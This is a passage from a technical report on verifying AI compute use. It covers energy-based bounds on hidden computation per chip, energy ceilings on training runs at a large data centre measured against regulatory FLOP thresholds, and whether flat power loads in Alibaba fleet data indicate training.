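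At 10% declared use, the two runs averaged 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of under 1%, and the cheating run hid 0.19 of a machine. At 21.6% it hid 0.41, the most that passed and a little over half of the 0.72 that the formula allows at that level. Above about 24%, the hidden work no longer fitted into the window, because the chip ran it more slowly than the published peak. For an inspector who has only a meter and the declared format, the worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

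This is good evidence that equal energy doesn't mean equal computation, but weaker evidence that an operator could hide anything valuable. The hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In a later experiment, realistic language-model work used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy that ran hidden computation equal to 0.41 of a machine's would be enough for only about 0.09. The cheat also works only if the declared work happens to use data that takes little energy to process, or if the inspector doesn't look at the data.

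### What further checks add

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β* falls as the inspector learns more or assumes more about the cheat. Each row of the table includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| Check or assumption added | What changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector confirms the declared number format | Declared work costs 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Inspector knows the clock speed and memory locality | Not measured | – |
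| Inspector re-runs the declared work | Uncertainty in its cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles the language-model work measured | Its lowest cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip stays loaded throughout | Overhead band narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

An inspector who re-runs the declared work on a trusted chip, using the real data, can measure the energy it uses instead of allowing for the full range it could use. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between the inspector's chip and the operator's. Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3% of the first, which would put β* at 0.29 to 0.32. The 0.34 in the table allows for a slightly larger difference of 0.05 pJ. A different type of chip could differ by much more, and a difference of 0.2 pJ would raise β* to 0.54.

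None of this works unless the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. Suppose the re-run work uses 2.19 pJ per operation on the inspector's chip. If the operator's chip ran more slowly, at a lower voltage, the same work might have used 1.46 pJ per operation. The inspector must then allow for a gap of 0.73 pJ, and the formula gives a β* of 0.98. Kimpson and colleagues likewise put it at about 1, so re-running the work would have helped the inspector very little.

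They see three possible ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't fake, the site could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. An inspector could then work out the voltage too, because each chip model has a fixed voltage for each speed. None of these methods is ready for use, so no inspector can yet achieve any figure below 1.16 in the table.

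Software might replace some of the re-running. Lee and colleagues can predict in about two seconds how much power the A100 will draw from a description of the work, with an average error of 8%. They also predicted the H100's power to within 7% using data from older chips. A bound has to cover the worst case, so an inspector can't treat the 8% average error as the uncertainty in the work's energy use. If they could, β* would be around 0.5. The software also needs the clock speed and voltage as inputs, so it doesn't remove the main obstacle.

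The largest proportional drop in the table, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what the cheater computes, not from anything the inspector observes. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but achieves nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested a more realistic workload. They converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, to 8-bit numbers and had it process real text. Each operation added 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They warn that other useful work might take less energy. The test also covered only running a model, and nobody has made the same measurement for training.

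This assumption doesn't depend on re-running anything. Using 2.53 pJ directly in the first row's calculation, while keeping the declared range at 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, gives a β* of about 0.40. Kimpson and colleagues don't give this combination, but it is probably the most realistic figure for an inspector today who has confirmed the number format and cares only about useful hidden work. An operator who can slow the clock would raise β* again.

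The final step uses the fact that a chip computing throughout the period can't have a cold chip's overhead. This reduces β* only from 0.071 to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains, and a trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would reduce β* to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider an inspector who worries only about hidden training and assumes it would use 16-bit numbers. β* is then 0.66 with the number format confirmed and 0.23 after re-running the declared work. They argue that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. The 16-bit assumption is less safe on newer chips, because 8-bit floating-point formats are now an option for training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training software for Nvidia's B300 that supports one such format, MXFP8.

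### Why smoothing doesn't affect the result

Unlike the cadence detector, the energy budget uses only the total, which smoothing barely changes over a long period.

Over a short period, a change in a battery's charge can distort the energy measurement. The rack battery in *EasyRider* could power its rack throughout a 10-second test like those on the A100, so a meter on the grid side might record none of the energy used. An inspector should therefore measure for weeks, or record the battery's charge at the start and end.

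Battery losses act like additional overhead. If the inspector can determine them only to within 10 W per chip, the overhead band grows by 10 W. That raises β* only slightly in the first row of the table, from 1.16 to 1.19, but in the last row it raises β* from 0.059 to 0.071, which cancels the gain from the final step. An operator could overstate the battery's losses and use the difference for hidden computation.

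Filler software adds to the total. The inspector could treat filler as declared work and check it the same way as the rest. Treating it as overhead would make the bound much looser, because the estimated 180 W per chip for a filler like Meta's is more than four times the A100's entire overhead band.

Smoothing may also make it harder for inspectors to tighten the bound in future. The formula allows the energy per operation and the overhead to change freely from moment to moment, so a second-by-second record contains no more information about total computation than its sum does. In real chips, power and clock speed can change only in certain ways. Kimpson and colleagues expect that modelling these restrictions could give a tighter bound from a detailed record. Nobody has done this yet, and it would presumably work less well on a smoothed record.

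### How far to trust the figures

The calculation assumes that the operator did the declared work, which a power meter can't confirm. If the operator never did it, all the energy set aside for it would be available for something else. With the experiment's figures, a false declaration of 41% use would be enough to cover hidden 8-bit work that filled the chip. An inspector therefore has to check the declared work by other means, such as the sample re-runs that Baker and colleagues propose, before relying on the bound.

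All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster, with one version of Nvidia's driver. The most serious gap is the narrow range of clock speeds. If a slower clock cut the energy of every operation by a factor of 1.5, the lowest energy per hidden operation would fall to 0.34 pJ and the declared range would widen to 0.73–2.19 pJ. β* would then rise from 1.16 to about 1.5. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since a slower chip also has less spare capacity, but it shows that 1.16 is not a safe upper limit for an operator who controls the clock, which is the kind of operator Kimpson and colleagues have in mind.

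Newer chips would give different numbers, but it isn't clear whether they would be higher or lower. If a chip could run its hidden format four times as fast as its declared one, with everything else unchanged, β* would be about 1.56. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that the time a matrix multiplication takes can depend on the data. Spare capacity would then depend on the data too, but the formula calculates it from published peak speeds.

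The energy readings come from the A100's own counter, which a real inspector would have no reason to trust. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% tolerance from its documentation for much older chips. Independent tests suggest this is about right. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared Nvidia's power sensors with an external meter and found that the A100's sensor read 5.4% low even with a careful procedure. Running a job once and accepting the reported figures gave errors of up to 70%, partly because the A100's sensor samples only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source external meter, found that Nvidia's instantaneous readings on a workstation chip agreed reasonably well with the meter's but missed rapid changes.

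This kind of error probably has little effect on the headline figure. β* depends on ratios of energies, so a sensor that reads 5% low throughout gives the same result as a perfect one. The measurement windows were also long and steady, which suits a slow sensor. Problems arise when the inspector applies values from the chip's counter to readings from a meter on the power feed, because the two instruments may disagree by several per cent and the external meter also records conversion losses and cooling. Both effects widen the overhead band.

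No version of the bound exists yet for a whole site. If identical chips all run the same declared format, adding up each of the two limits across the chips gives the same fraction as for one chip. But real sites mix chip models and formats and share cooling and power supplies, and the operator decides which chips do the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A simpler ceiling based on a site's total electricity use avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't rely on the declared work.

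A small fraction of hidden work per chip can add up to a large amount across a site. Even if the most favourable figure, 0.059, held across a site with 10,000 A100s, the hidden work could equal the full output of 590 of them.

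## A 150 MW site over 100 days: from electricity used to a ceiling on training

The hidden-compute bound (β) relies on the operator's declaration, but an inspector doesn't need one to estimate the largest training run a site's electricity could have supported. Meta's cluster is a convenient example because Ardestani and colleagues give both its chip count and its power budget. Suppose the site's meter shows an average draw of 150 MW over 100 days.

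### From electricity to operations

In 100 days there are 2,400 hours, so the site uses 360 GWh, or about 1.3 × 10^15 joules. The largest possible amount of training is

C = E × s × η

where E is the metered energy, s is the share that reaches the AI chips, and η is the most operations the chips can do per joule.

The share s depends on how much power everything else at the site uses. At Meta's limit of 1,020 W each, the 83,000 chips draw at most 85 MW, or 56% of the total. The other 65 MW goes to processors, switches, storage, fans and losses in power conversion. In each rack, Meta budgets 34.6 kW for the chips and their memory, 9.4 kW for the switches that link them and 3.6 kW for ordinary processors. The network between racks uses another 8% of the site's power.

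It isn't entirely clear whether Meta's 150 MW includes cooling for the buildings. The site has 60 main switchboards, and Meta has traditionally allowed 2.5 MW of computing equipment on each, which comes to exactly 150 MW without cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates data centre capacity, also suggests that the figure excludes cooling. It puts the power of all computing equipment at 1.74 times the power of the chips, which would give the chips 86 MW. If the 150 MW also covered cooling, Epoch's usual allowance would leave only 72 MW for the chips. A ceiling should use 86 MW, because an inspector who subtracts too much overhead could clear a site that broke the rules.

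For η, Nvidia lists a peak of 720 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision for a rack of 72 chips, and half that at 16-bit. These figures assume sparsity, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers in each is zero. Epoch halves the figures because most frontier training doesn't use sparsity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists the speeds per chip without sparsity as 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit, 5 × 10^15 at 8-bit and 10 × 10^15 at 4-bit.

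A chip that maintained its 8-bit peak on 1,020 W would do 4.9 trillion operations per joule, or 2.45 trillion at 16-bit. These figures are too high, because the chip is rated at 1,200 W and runs slightly slower on less power.

| Number format | Ceiling at full published speed | At 40% of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
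| 4-bit | 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The 40% figure is a round assumption for a well-tuned training run. It helps estimate what a site probably did, but an inspector can't use it as a limit because a skilled operator might exceed it.

According to Epoch, most frontier training now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the 8-bit row matters most. An inspector who knew only the total energy used, not how the site divided its power, would have to assume that all 150 MW reached the chips, which would make the 8-bit ceiling 6.4 × 10^27.

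At full load, the energy reading gives the same ceiling as the chip count. Multiplying 83,000 chips by their peak speed and by the number of seconds in 100 days also gives 3.6 × 10^27 operations. The energy reading helps only when a site draws much less power than its chips could, or when the inspector doesn't know how many chips there are.

### How little energy a threshold run needs

Reversing this calculation gives the minimum energy that a training run of a given size could use. The third column below shows the energy for the chips alone, and the fourth adds the site's usual overhead.

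| Run | Format | Chips only | Whole site | Time at full speed | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 16-bit | 1.1 GWh | 2.0 GWh | 13 hours | 33 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8-bit | 0.57 GWh | 1.0 GWh | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 11 GWh | 20 GWh | 5.6 days | 14 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 5.7 GWh | 10 GWh | 2.8 days | 7 days |

The whole-site figures assume full speed. At 40%, the site would use about two and a half times as much.

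Several laws use these two thresholds to impose duties on developers, but they don't cap the size of a run. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on such models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

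The Commission may also change the threshold, and better hardware efficiency is one reason listed in the law. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Brookings, a think tank, reports that critics worry companies will stay just below the threshold. An energy ceiling is far too loose to show whether a company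 stayed just below it or went slightly over.

Congress has not settled on a federal threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would all let the government block dangerous models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes a separate draft, which it attributes to Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold is too low. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy Meta's site for at least 28 days at 8-bit precision, or 70 days at 40% of peak speed.

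### When a low reading can exclude a run

The reading rules out a run of 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision only if it is below 5.7 GWh, an average of 2.4 MW over 100 days.

A site like Meta's would exceed that even when idle. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, found that a server with eight H100 chips drew 1.86 kW when idle, 22% of what it drew in a stress test. If Meta's whole site idled at the same fraction, it would draw 33 MW and use 79 GWh in 100 days. By the formula above, 79 GWh allows a run of 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The inspector could therefore not exclude a 10^26 run even if the chips had been idle throughout.

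Subtracting the idle power would help only if the inspector knew it very precisely. The A100 experiment left an uncertainty of 41 W per chip. Across 83,000 chips, that amounts to 8.2 GWh over 100 days, which is more than the 5.7 GWh minimum.

The test therefore works best on small or switched-off sites and for high thresholds. For example, a site with these chips that averaged less than 24 MW over 100 days could not have done a 10^27 run at 8-bit precision. An inspector should still leave some margin, because chips do more operations per joule when they run slowly. In Meta's projections, cutting a chip's power by 25% reduces its performance by only 12%. The figure of 4.9 trillion operations per joule roughly allows for that much slowing, but an operator could slow the chips further. If the extra slowing cut the energy per operation by another third, the limit for a 10^27 run would fall from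 24 MW to 16 MW.

The period also has to be long enough, because a run that stays under 2.4 MW can still reach 10^26 FLOP if it lasts longer than 100 days. Over a full year, an average of 0.65 MW would in principle suffice.

At 40% of peak speed and with Meta's overheads, a 1 MW site with about 550 of these chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days. A site that small is hard to pick out in utility records.

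### Why a high reading proves nothing

A site that uses 360 GWh could have trained a very large model, but many other activities draw as much power. In the experiment by Latif and colleagues, the server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a 13-billion-parameter language model. A stress test that multiplied matrices for no purpose drew 7.97 kW. Filler software of the kind Meta uses for smoothing also draws about as much power as training, and cryptocurrency mining could too.

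Inference could also account for all 360 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, which it considers rather high, although long inputs and reasoning models can need much more. At 0.3 watt-hours each, 360 GWh would power 1.2 trillion queries, or 12 billion a day for 100 days. A popular service could plausibly need a large part of that, so an operator could credibly say that the site serves users.

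Even an inspector who was sure that the site only did training could not tell from its electricity use whether it had done one large run. A hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP use about as much energy as one run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on their final training runs.

The same training job can also use very different amounts of energy. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same pictures for the same number of passes, changing only the batch size, the number of images the chips process before each update to the model. With batches of 512, training took almost 27 hours and 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, it took about five hours and 30 kWh. The server drew less power with the smaller batches, but it ran so much longer that it used about four times the energy. A high total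 may therefore only reflect inefficient use of the chips.

### A check against Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. Meta's site would use that much in 86 days at 150 MW.

Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours at 700 W per chip. It multiplies by 2.03 for other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average power during training is below the peak. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

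An inspector who knew that the chips were H100s and how long they had run would have calculated an 8-bit ceiling of 1.75 × 10^27. The actual run reached 29% of that. An inspector who knew only the 310 GWh figure, and assumed the newer chips and overheads of Meta's site, would have calculated a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^27, about six times the actual run.

At Grok 4's energy use per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 62 GWh, compared with a theoretical minimum of 10 GWh at Meta's site. Real runs are therefore likely to use several times the minimum, but a finding that a site stayed below a threshold can't be based on that assumption.

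The comparison is rough. Epoch scaled up both the chip hours and the operation count from what is known about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague. The two numbers are therefore not independent measurements. A better test would need metered energy and an exact operation count for the same run, and no frontier developer appears to have published both.

### What raises the ceiling

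The ceiling depends on which chips the site has, and an outside inspector often has to guess. Epoch usually infers the chip type from records of which company bought what and when. Dividing published 8-bit and 4-bit speeds by rated power gives the following figures for recent Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Rated power | 8-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 2.8 trillion | Not supported |
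| GB200 | 1,200 W | 4.2 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 3.6 trillion | 10.7 trillion |

On paper, the GB200 does about 1.5 times as much computation per joule as the H100, but Meta reports twice the performance per watt in practice. Its planners found that, within the same 150 MW, 86,000 GB200 chips would train 1.9 times as fast as 108,000 H100s. Part of the extra gain comes from running the chips below their rated power, and part from faster connections, which reduce the time chips spend waiting. An inspector who wrongly believed that the site held 108,000 H100s would set the 8-bit ceiling at 1.8 × 10^27, about half the correct figure.

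A newer chip doesn't always raise the ceiling. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but a higher power rating, so it performs fewer 8-bit operations per joule. Its advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which SemiAnalysis lists as 50% faster than on the GB200. If developers learn to train large models mainly in 4-bit numbers, the ceiling for Meta's site would double to 7.2 × 10^27, and the minimum energy for a 10^26 run would fall to 2.8 GWh. *Article 51* counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision.

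Errors in the meter matter less, and some are harmless. Meta's engineers checked the power sensors in its racks against an oscilloscope and found that the sensors consistently read too high. Readings that are too high slightly raise the ceiling on training, but they never cause a site to be cleared wrongly.

Electricity that bypasses the meter is a more serious problem, because it could let the site do more training than the calculated ceiling. Ten megawatts of unmetered generation for 100 days would supply 24 GWh, enough for a run of up to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision with Meta's overheads. On-site generation is common at AI data centres. The site where xAI trained Grok 4 appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines, so a meter on the grid connection would have missed most of the 310 GWh.

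Turbines need fuel and, in the United States, an air-quality permit, and both leave records. Permit records can miss some turbines, however. Epoch notes that xAI may have installed turbines before receiving permits. An inspector needs meters on the grid connection and every generator, or a meter further inside the site that measures power from all sources.

An operator can also split a run between sites. Epoch's best guess is that companies will keep training mostly in single data centres for the next year or so, because splitting a run adds points of failure and single sites are growing quickly enough. It also notes that splitting lets a company use spare power in several places. Meta's 150 MW site already belongs to a 1 GW cluster, so the ceiling for that site alone is a poor guide to the largest run Meta could do.

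To rule out a training run split across sites, the inspector has to add up the ceilings of all the sites that could have taken part. Ten sites that could each have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP are each below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but together they could have done twice the limit. The total also has to include sites the inspector hasn't found.

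## Alibaba's 155,410-chip fleet: does a missing daily rhythm point to training?

An inspector can't tell from total energy use what kind of work a site did, so they might look at how its load varies over the day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the usual expectation that training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while the load from inference follows user demand, with clear daily and weekly patterns and occasional surges.

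Earlier measurements in commercial clouds support this. A page of technical notes called *training vs inference* quotes a study in which training had higher average and peak power than inference, which had a daily pattern. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar cloud measurements by Patel and colleagues, in which training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.

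On this view, an inspector should suspect training when a site's load is flat and close to its maximum. These two signs need separate tests because a load can be flat without being near the maximum. The best public test of flatness comes from Alibaba.

### Power rebuilt from job records

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of records from a fleet of 155,410 AI chips that 81 Alibaba departments share. The departments run businesses such as online shopping, advertising and logistics. About 55% of the work is online inference, 22% offline inference and 20% training.

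The records exclude the pre-training of the largest models, which usually takes place on dedicated clusters. The biggest generative AI job used more than 2,000 chips at once and a little over 800,000 chip-hours. At the H100's full 8-bit speed, 800,000 chip-hours would be about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The records can therefore show whether a flat load occurs without a very large training run, but not how often very large runs produce one.

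Alibaba published no power readings. In September 2026, Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the fleet's power for 4,439 hours over 185 days from hourly records of chip use. For each group of chips doing the same type of work, the energy is

E = T × w × [φ + (1 − φ) × g(u)]

T is the chip's rated power and w is the number of chip-hours. φ is the share of rated power that a chip draws when a job holds it but leaves it idle, and Li sets this share at 0.20. Utilisation, u, measures how busy the chip's processing units are, and g(u) converts utilisation into power, using a different curve for each type of work. At full utilisation, a chip draws 100% of its rated power in training, 88% in offline inference and 64% in online inference.

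Li also assumes that a chip serving users always draws at least 43% of its rated power, because generating text keeps its memory busy even when its processing units are mostly waiting. The model then adds the power of ordinary processors and unassigned chips, and multiplies the total by a PUE of 1.2.

The result is an average of 55.8 MW. Li repeated the calculation 300 times with different assumptions, and 90% of the averages fell between about 46 and 69 MW. Within a day, power in the highest hour exceeded power in the lowest by an average of 3.42 MW, or 6.13% of the fleet's power. Power was typically lowest at hour 06 and highest at hour 17, in the trace's local time.

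About half of this small typical swing comes from ups and downs at irregular times. If the peak came at the same hour every day, averaging the days together would leave the swing intact, but in Li's averaged day it shrinks to 3.04%.

The load factor over the whole period was 0.82, which seems low for such a flat load. It was low mostly because the fleet's average power rose by 39%, from 46.3 MW in the first week to 64.3 MW in the last. A load that grew by this much but never varied within a week would have a load factor of about 0.87. Over a single day with a 6% swing, the load factor is about 0.97. An inspector should therefore calculate it over days or weeks, because over months it partly measures how fast the operator installs chips.

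Some of the flatness comes from Li's assumptions, because the 43% floor limits how far the power of serving chips can fall at night. The floor is plausible for a chip that is answering requests, since online inference drew between 36% and 93% of rated power in the 92 relevant public measurements that Li compared with the model. A chip that has an AI model loaded but no requests to answer might draw much less. Online serving at its floor accounts for 13.8% of the computing equipment's power. If all of that disappeared every night, the swing would grow by no more than about 14 percentage points, to roughly 20%.

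The model's power estimate for ordinary processors, which make up 31% of the total, is also uncertain because nobody has checked it against a meter. The model assumes a constant PUE, so it leaves out any changes in cooling load with the weather. Those changes could give a real site a daily rhythm whatever its chips were doing.

An inspector would also usually measure one site, while Li's headline figures combine 17 clusters. Combining clusters smooths the load, but less than it would if Alibaba's clusters didn't tend to rise and fall together. By Li's estimate, a cluster a tenth the size of another would vary about twice as much relative to its average. That estimate is rough, and the data also fit anything from almost no difference to nearly three times as much variation. A single site that mainly serves users could therefore have a much clearer daily rhythm than the whole fleet.

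### Why a fleet that serves people looks flat

Alibaba's job records show that its users have a daily rhythm. Li, Yang and colleagues found that utilisation of chips doing online inference rises and falls with demand. Training utilisation has no such pattern, although departments request more chips for both kinds of work during the day than late at night.

Much of the daily rhythm disappears when utilisation is converted into power. Median utilisation in online inference is only 6%, and at that level a serving chip draws little more than its minimum power. By Li's curve, doubling its utilisation to 12% raises its power by only about 4%. User traffic could therefore vary considerably with little effect on power draw.

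Other jobs also use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Departments reserve enough chips for daytime peaks, equipment failures and special events, which leaves many idle at night. Alibaba pays departments a rebate to release these chips temporarily, and its scheduler, SpotGPU, lends them at a discount to low-priority jobs. The released capacity peaks around midnight at up to 10,000 chip-hours. If that figure covers a single hour, it is about 6% of the fleet. On average, other jobs use 90% of what departments release. When a department wants its chips back, SpotGPU stops the borrowing job, which takes 13 seconds on average.

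Almost all of Alibaba's offline inference runs at low priority, so it can use whatever capacity online services leave free. Low-priority jobs raise the share of chips in use from 68% to 93%. Li's reconstruction shows that this also makes power use steadier. Within a typical cluster, the variations in power from different types of work partly cancel, so total power varies only about 65% as much as it would if they were independent.

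Alibaba gives idle chips work to save money, and any operator with expensive chips has the same incentive. A flat load may therefore mean only that a fleet is well managed.

Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated this process using 98,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Online inference always got chips first, and queued jobs used the rest. Total power often varied less when the two were mixed than with either alone. Inference demand rose from midday into the evening while the queued work declined, so the total stayed flatter through the day than either part.

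The smoothing works less well over short periods. At intermediate mixtures, power still changed a lot from one 15-minute interval to the next, because queued jobs only partly offset short-term changes in inference demand. An inspector with 15-minute readings might therefore find signs of online inference in a load with almost no daily rhythm. But the simulation leaves out cooling and batteries, and either could affect these short-term changes. Li looked for the same relationship between workload mix and variability in Alibaba's clusters, but the data were too noisy to confirm or reject it.

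The queued jobs in the simulation represented training. An operator could likewise serve users during the day and train on the spare chips at night. The combined load would look much like one where offline inference filled the gaps.

### Load factor depends on how busy a site is

Vercellino and colleagues compared training and inference more directly. They measured the power of H100 servers ten times a second and used the results to simulate a year at two sites, excluding cooling. The 10 MW site trained an image generator and fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further), with job times based on records from Shanghai AI Lab. The 1 MW site answered coding and conversation requests, with request times based on Azure data.

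The table gives the load factor of each site at four levels of use, calculated from the reported ratios of peak to average power.

| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning site | Online inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

From 40% upwards, the two sites have almost the same load factor. A busy site has a high load factor because its power can't rise further once every server is in use. The inference site has the highest figure in the table.

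The training site also had a daily rhythm. Its users submitted more jobs after 8 a.m., with peaks after 4 p.m., and the pattern was clearest when 40 to 60% of servers were in use. At the inference site, requests rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m., and were more frequent on weekdays than at weekends. Both rhythms faded at 80% use.

These results don't cover a single large pre-training run, which would probably have a flatter load than a site that runs thousands of short jobs a day. The inference result at 80% use is somewhat artificial, because the simulated site turned away about 15% of its requests to keep response times acceptable. A commercial service would probably keep more chips in reserve, although it could still reach a high load factor by running offline work on them, as Alibaba does.

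### Steady load near the maximum

The load on Alibaba's fleet is flat through the day, but many of its chips run far below their power limits. A site whose load is both flat and close to its maximum might seem more likely to be training.

Training doesn't usually reach a server's rated power. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) compared training runs at two facilities, where the highest average for this type of server was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating.

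Busy inference servers draw a similar share of their rated power. Vercellino and colleagues used servers with four H100s and two CPUs, rated at 3.52 kW in total. When a server processed a large offline batch of prompts, its power levelled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the rating. Online inference reached the same level at 25 prompts per second. Across the simulated sites, the highest power was 80% of the rating for inference and 73% for training.

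Small differences between these percentages mean little, because the ratings cover different parts of a server and the chips' sensors can be wrong by about 5%. The fine-tuning tests may also understate how much power large training runs use, because they processed one example per chip at a time and moved many of the data structures used in training to ordinary memory, so the chips spent time waiting.

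Li's collection of published measurements shows the same overlap for individual chips.

| Type of work | Power as a share of the chip's rating |
|---|---|
| Training, average | 69–87% |
| Offline inference | 64–91% |
| Online inference | 36–93% |

The training range lies entirely within both inference ranges, so a chip that draws 80% of its rated power could be doing training or either kind of inference.

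Inference power varies so widely because inference has two phases. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token, or piece of text, at a time (decode). *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80 to 90% of rated power and decode at 40 to 60%. A service that summarises long documents therefore tends to draw more power than one that writes long answers to short questions.

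Some operators run prefill and decode on separate chips. In Alibaba's fleet, the average number of chips working this way rose from 1,041 to 3,841 over the six months. While busy, a group of chips that only does prefill could draw as much power as a training cluster.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded chip power in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs for *LLM-PowerTrace*. In both, extra work raised a chip's power only until the chip reached its power limit, and after that the work took longer. Inference with long prompts kept chips at the limit, and its power changed least from second to second. A heavily loaded inference server can therefore draw very steady power.

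Software settings can also change how long a chip runs near its maximum power. In *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested inference on a consumer graphics card and changed only how the software split long prompts into smaller pieces. Peak power barely changed, but the share of time near the maximum rose from 44% to 60%. Operators use this setting to stop long prompts from delaying short ones, so an inspector who counted hours near the maximum would partly be measuring a choice about response times.

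A mixture-of-experts model can draw less power during inference because it uses only some of its parts for each token. According to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), this leaves the chips that do decoding below their power limit.

An operator can also cap each chip's power, which reduces the gap in power draw between training and inference. Suppose training would draw 80% of a chip's rated power and decoding 55%. A cap at 60% would lower only training, shrinking the gap from 25 percentage points to 5. Caps are common for ordinary reasons. Meta, for example, normally limits chips to 85% of their rated power. If an inspector compares a capped site's power with the site's own highest reading instead of its rated power, the site may appear to run near its maximum all the time.

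Patel and colleagues probably found a clearer difference in their cloud measurements because operators keep spare chips for online services. The difference depends partly on this spare capacity, so it should shrink when chips are scarce or other jobs use the spare ones.

### Innocent work with little daily rhythm

Offline inference is the most obvious innocent explanation for a flat load, since nobody is waiting for the results. At Alibaba, this work includes testing models and generating data, but its utilisation dropped sharply at weekends. A load that stays flat through weekends and holidays may therefore fit a long training run slightly better than offline work that employees start during the week. However, this is one company's pattern, and an operator with a long enough queue could keep its chips busy all weekend.

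Reinforcement learning also produces steady inference. In this form of training, a model attempts many tasks and the training program updates it according to how well it did. The chips run inference to generate these attempts, and this can continue day and night. Because the results are used to update a model, an agreement that limits training should specify whether generating the attempts counts towards the limit.

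AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can keep working while their users sleep. More overnight work would probably weaken the daily rhythm of online inference, but it isn't clear by how much. Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) reports that a surge in demand for agents led the company to reorganise its AI business in March 2026. Alibaba's records date from 2025, before that surge.

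Users in different time zones flatten the load too. Suppose a site serves two equally large groups whose demand follows the same smooth daily wave, h hours apart. Their combined swing, as a share of average demand, is smaller than that of either group by a factor of

cos(πh/24)

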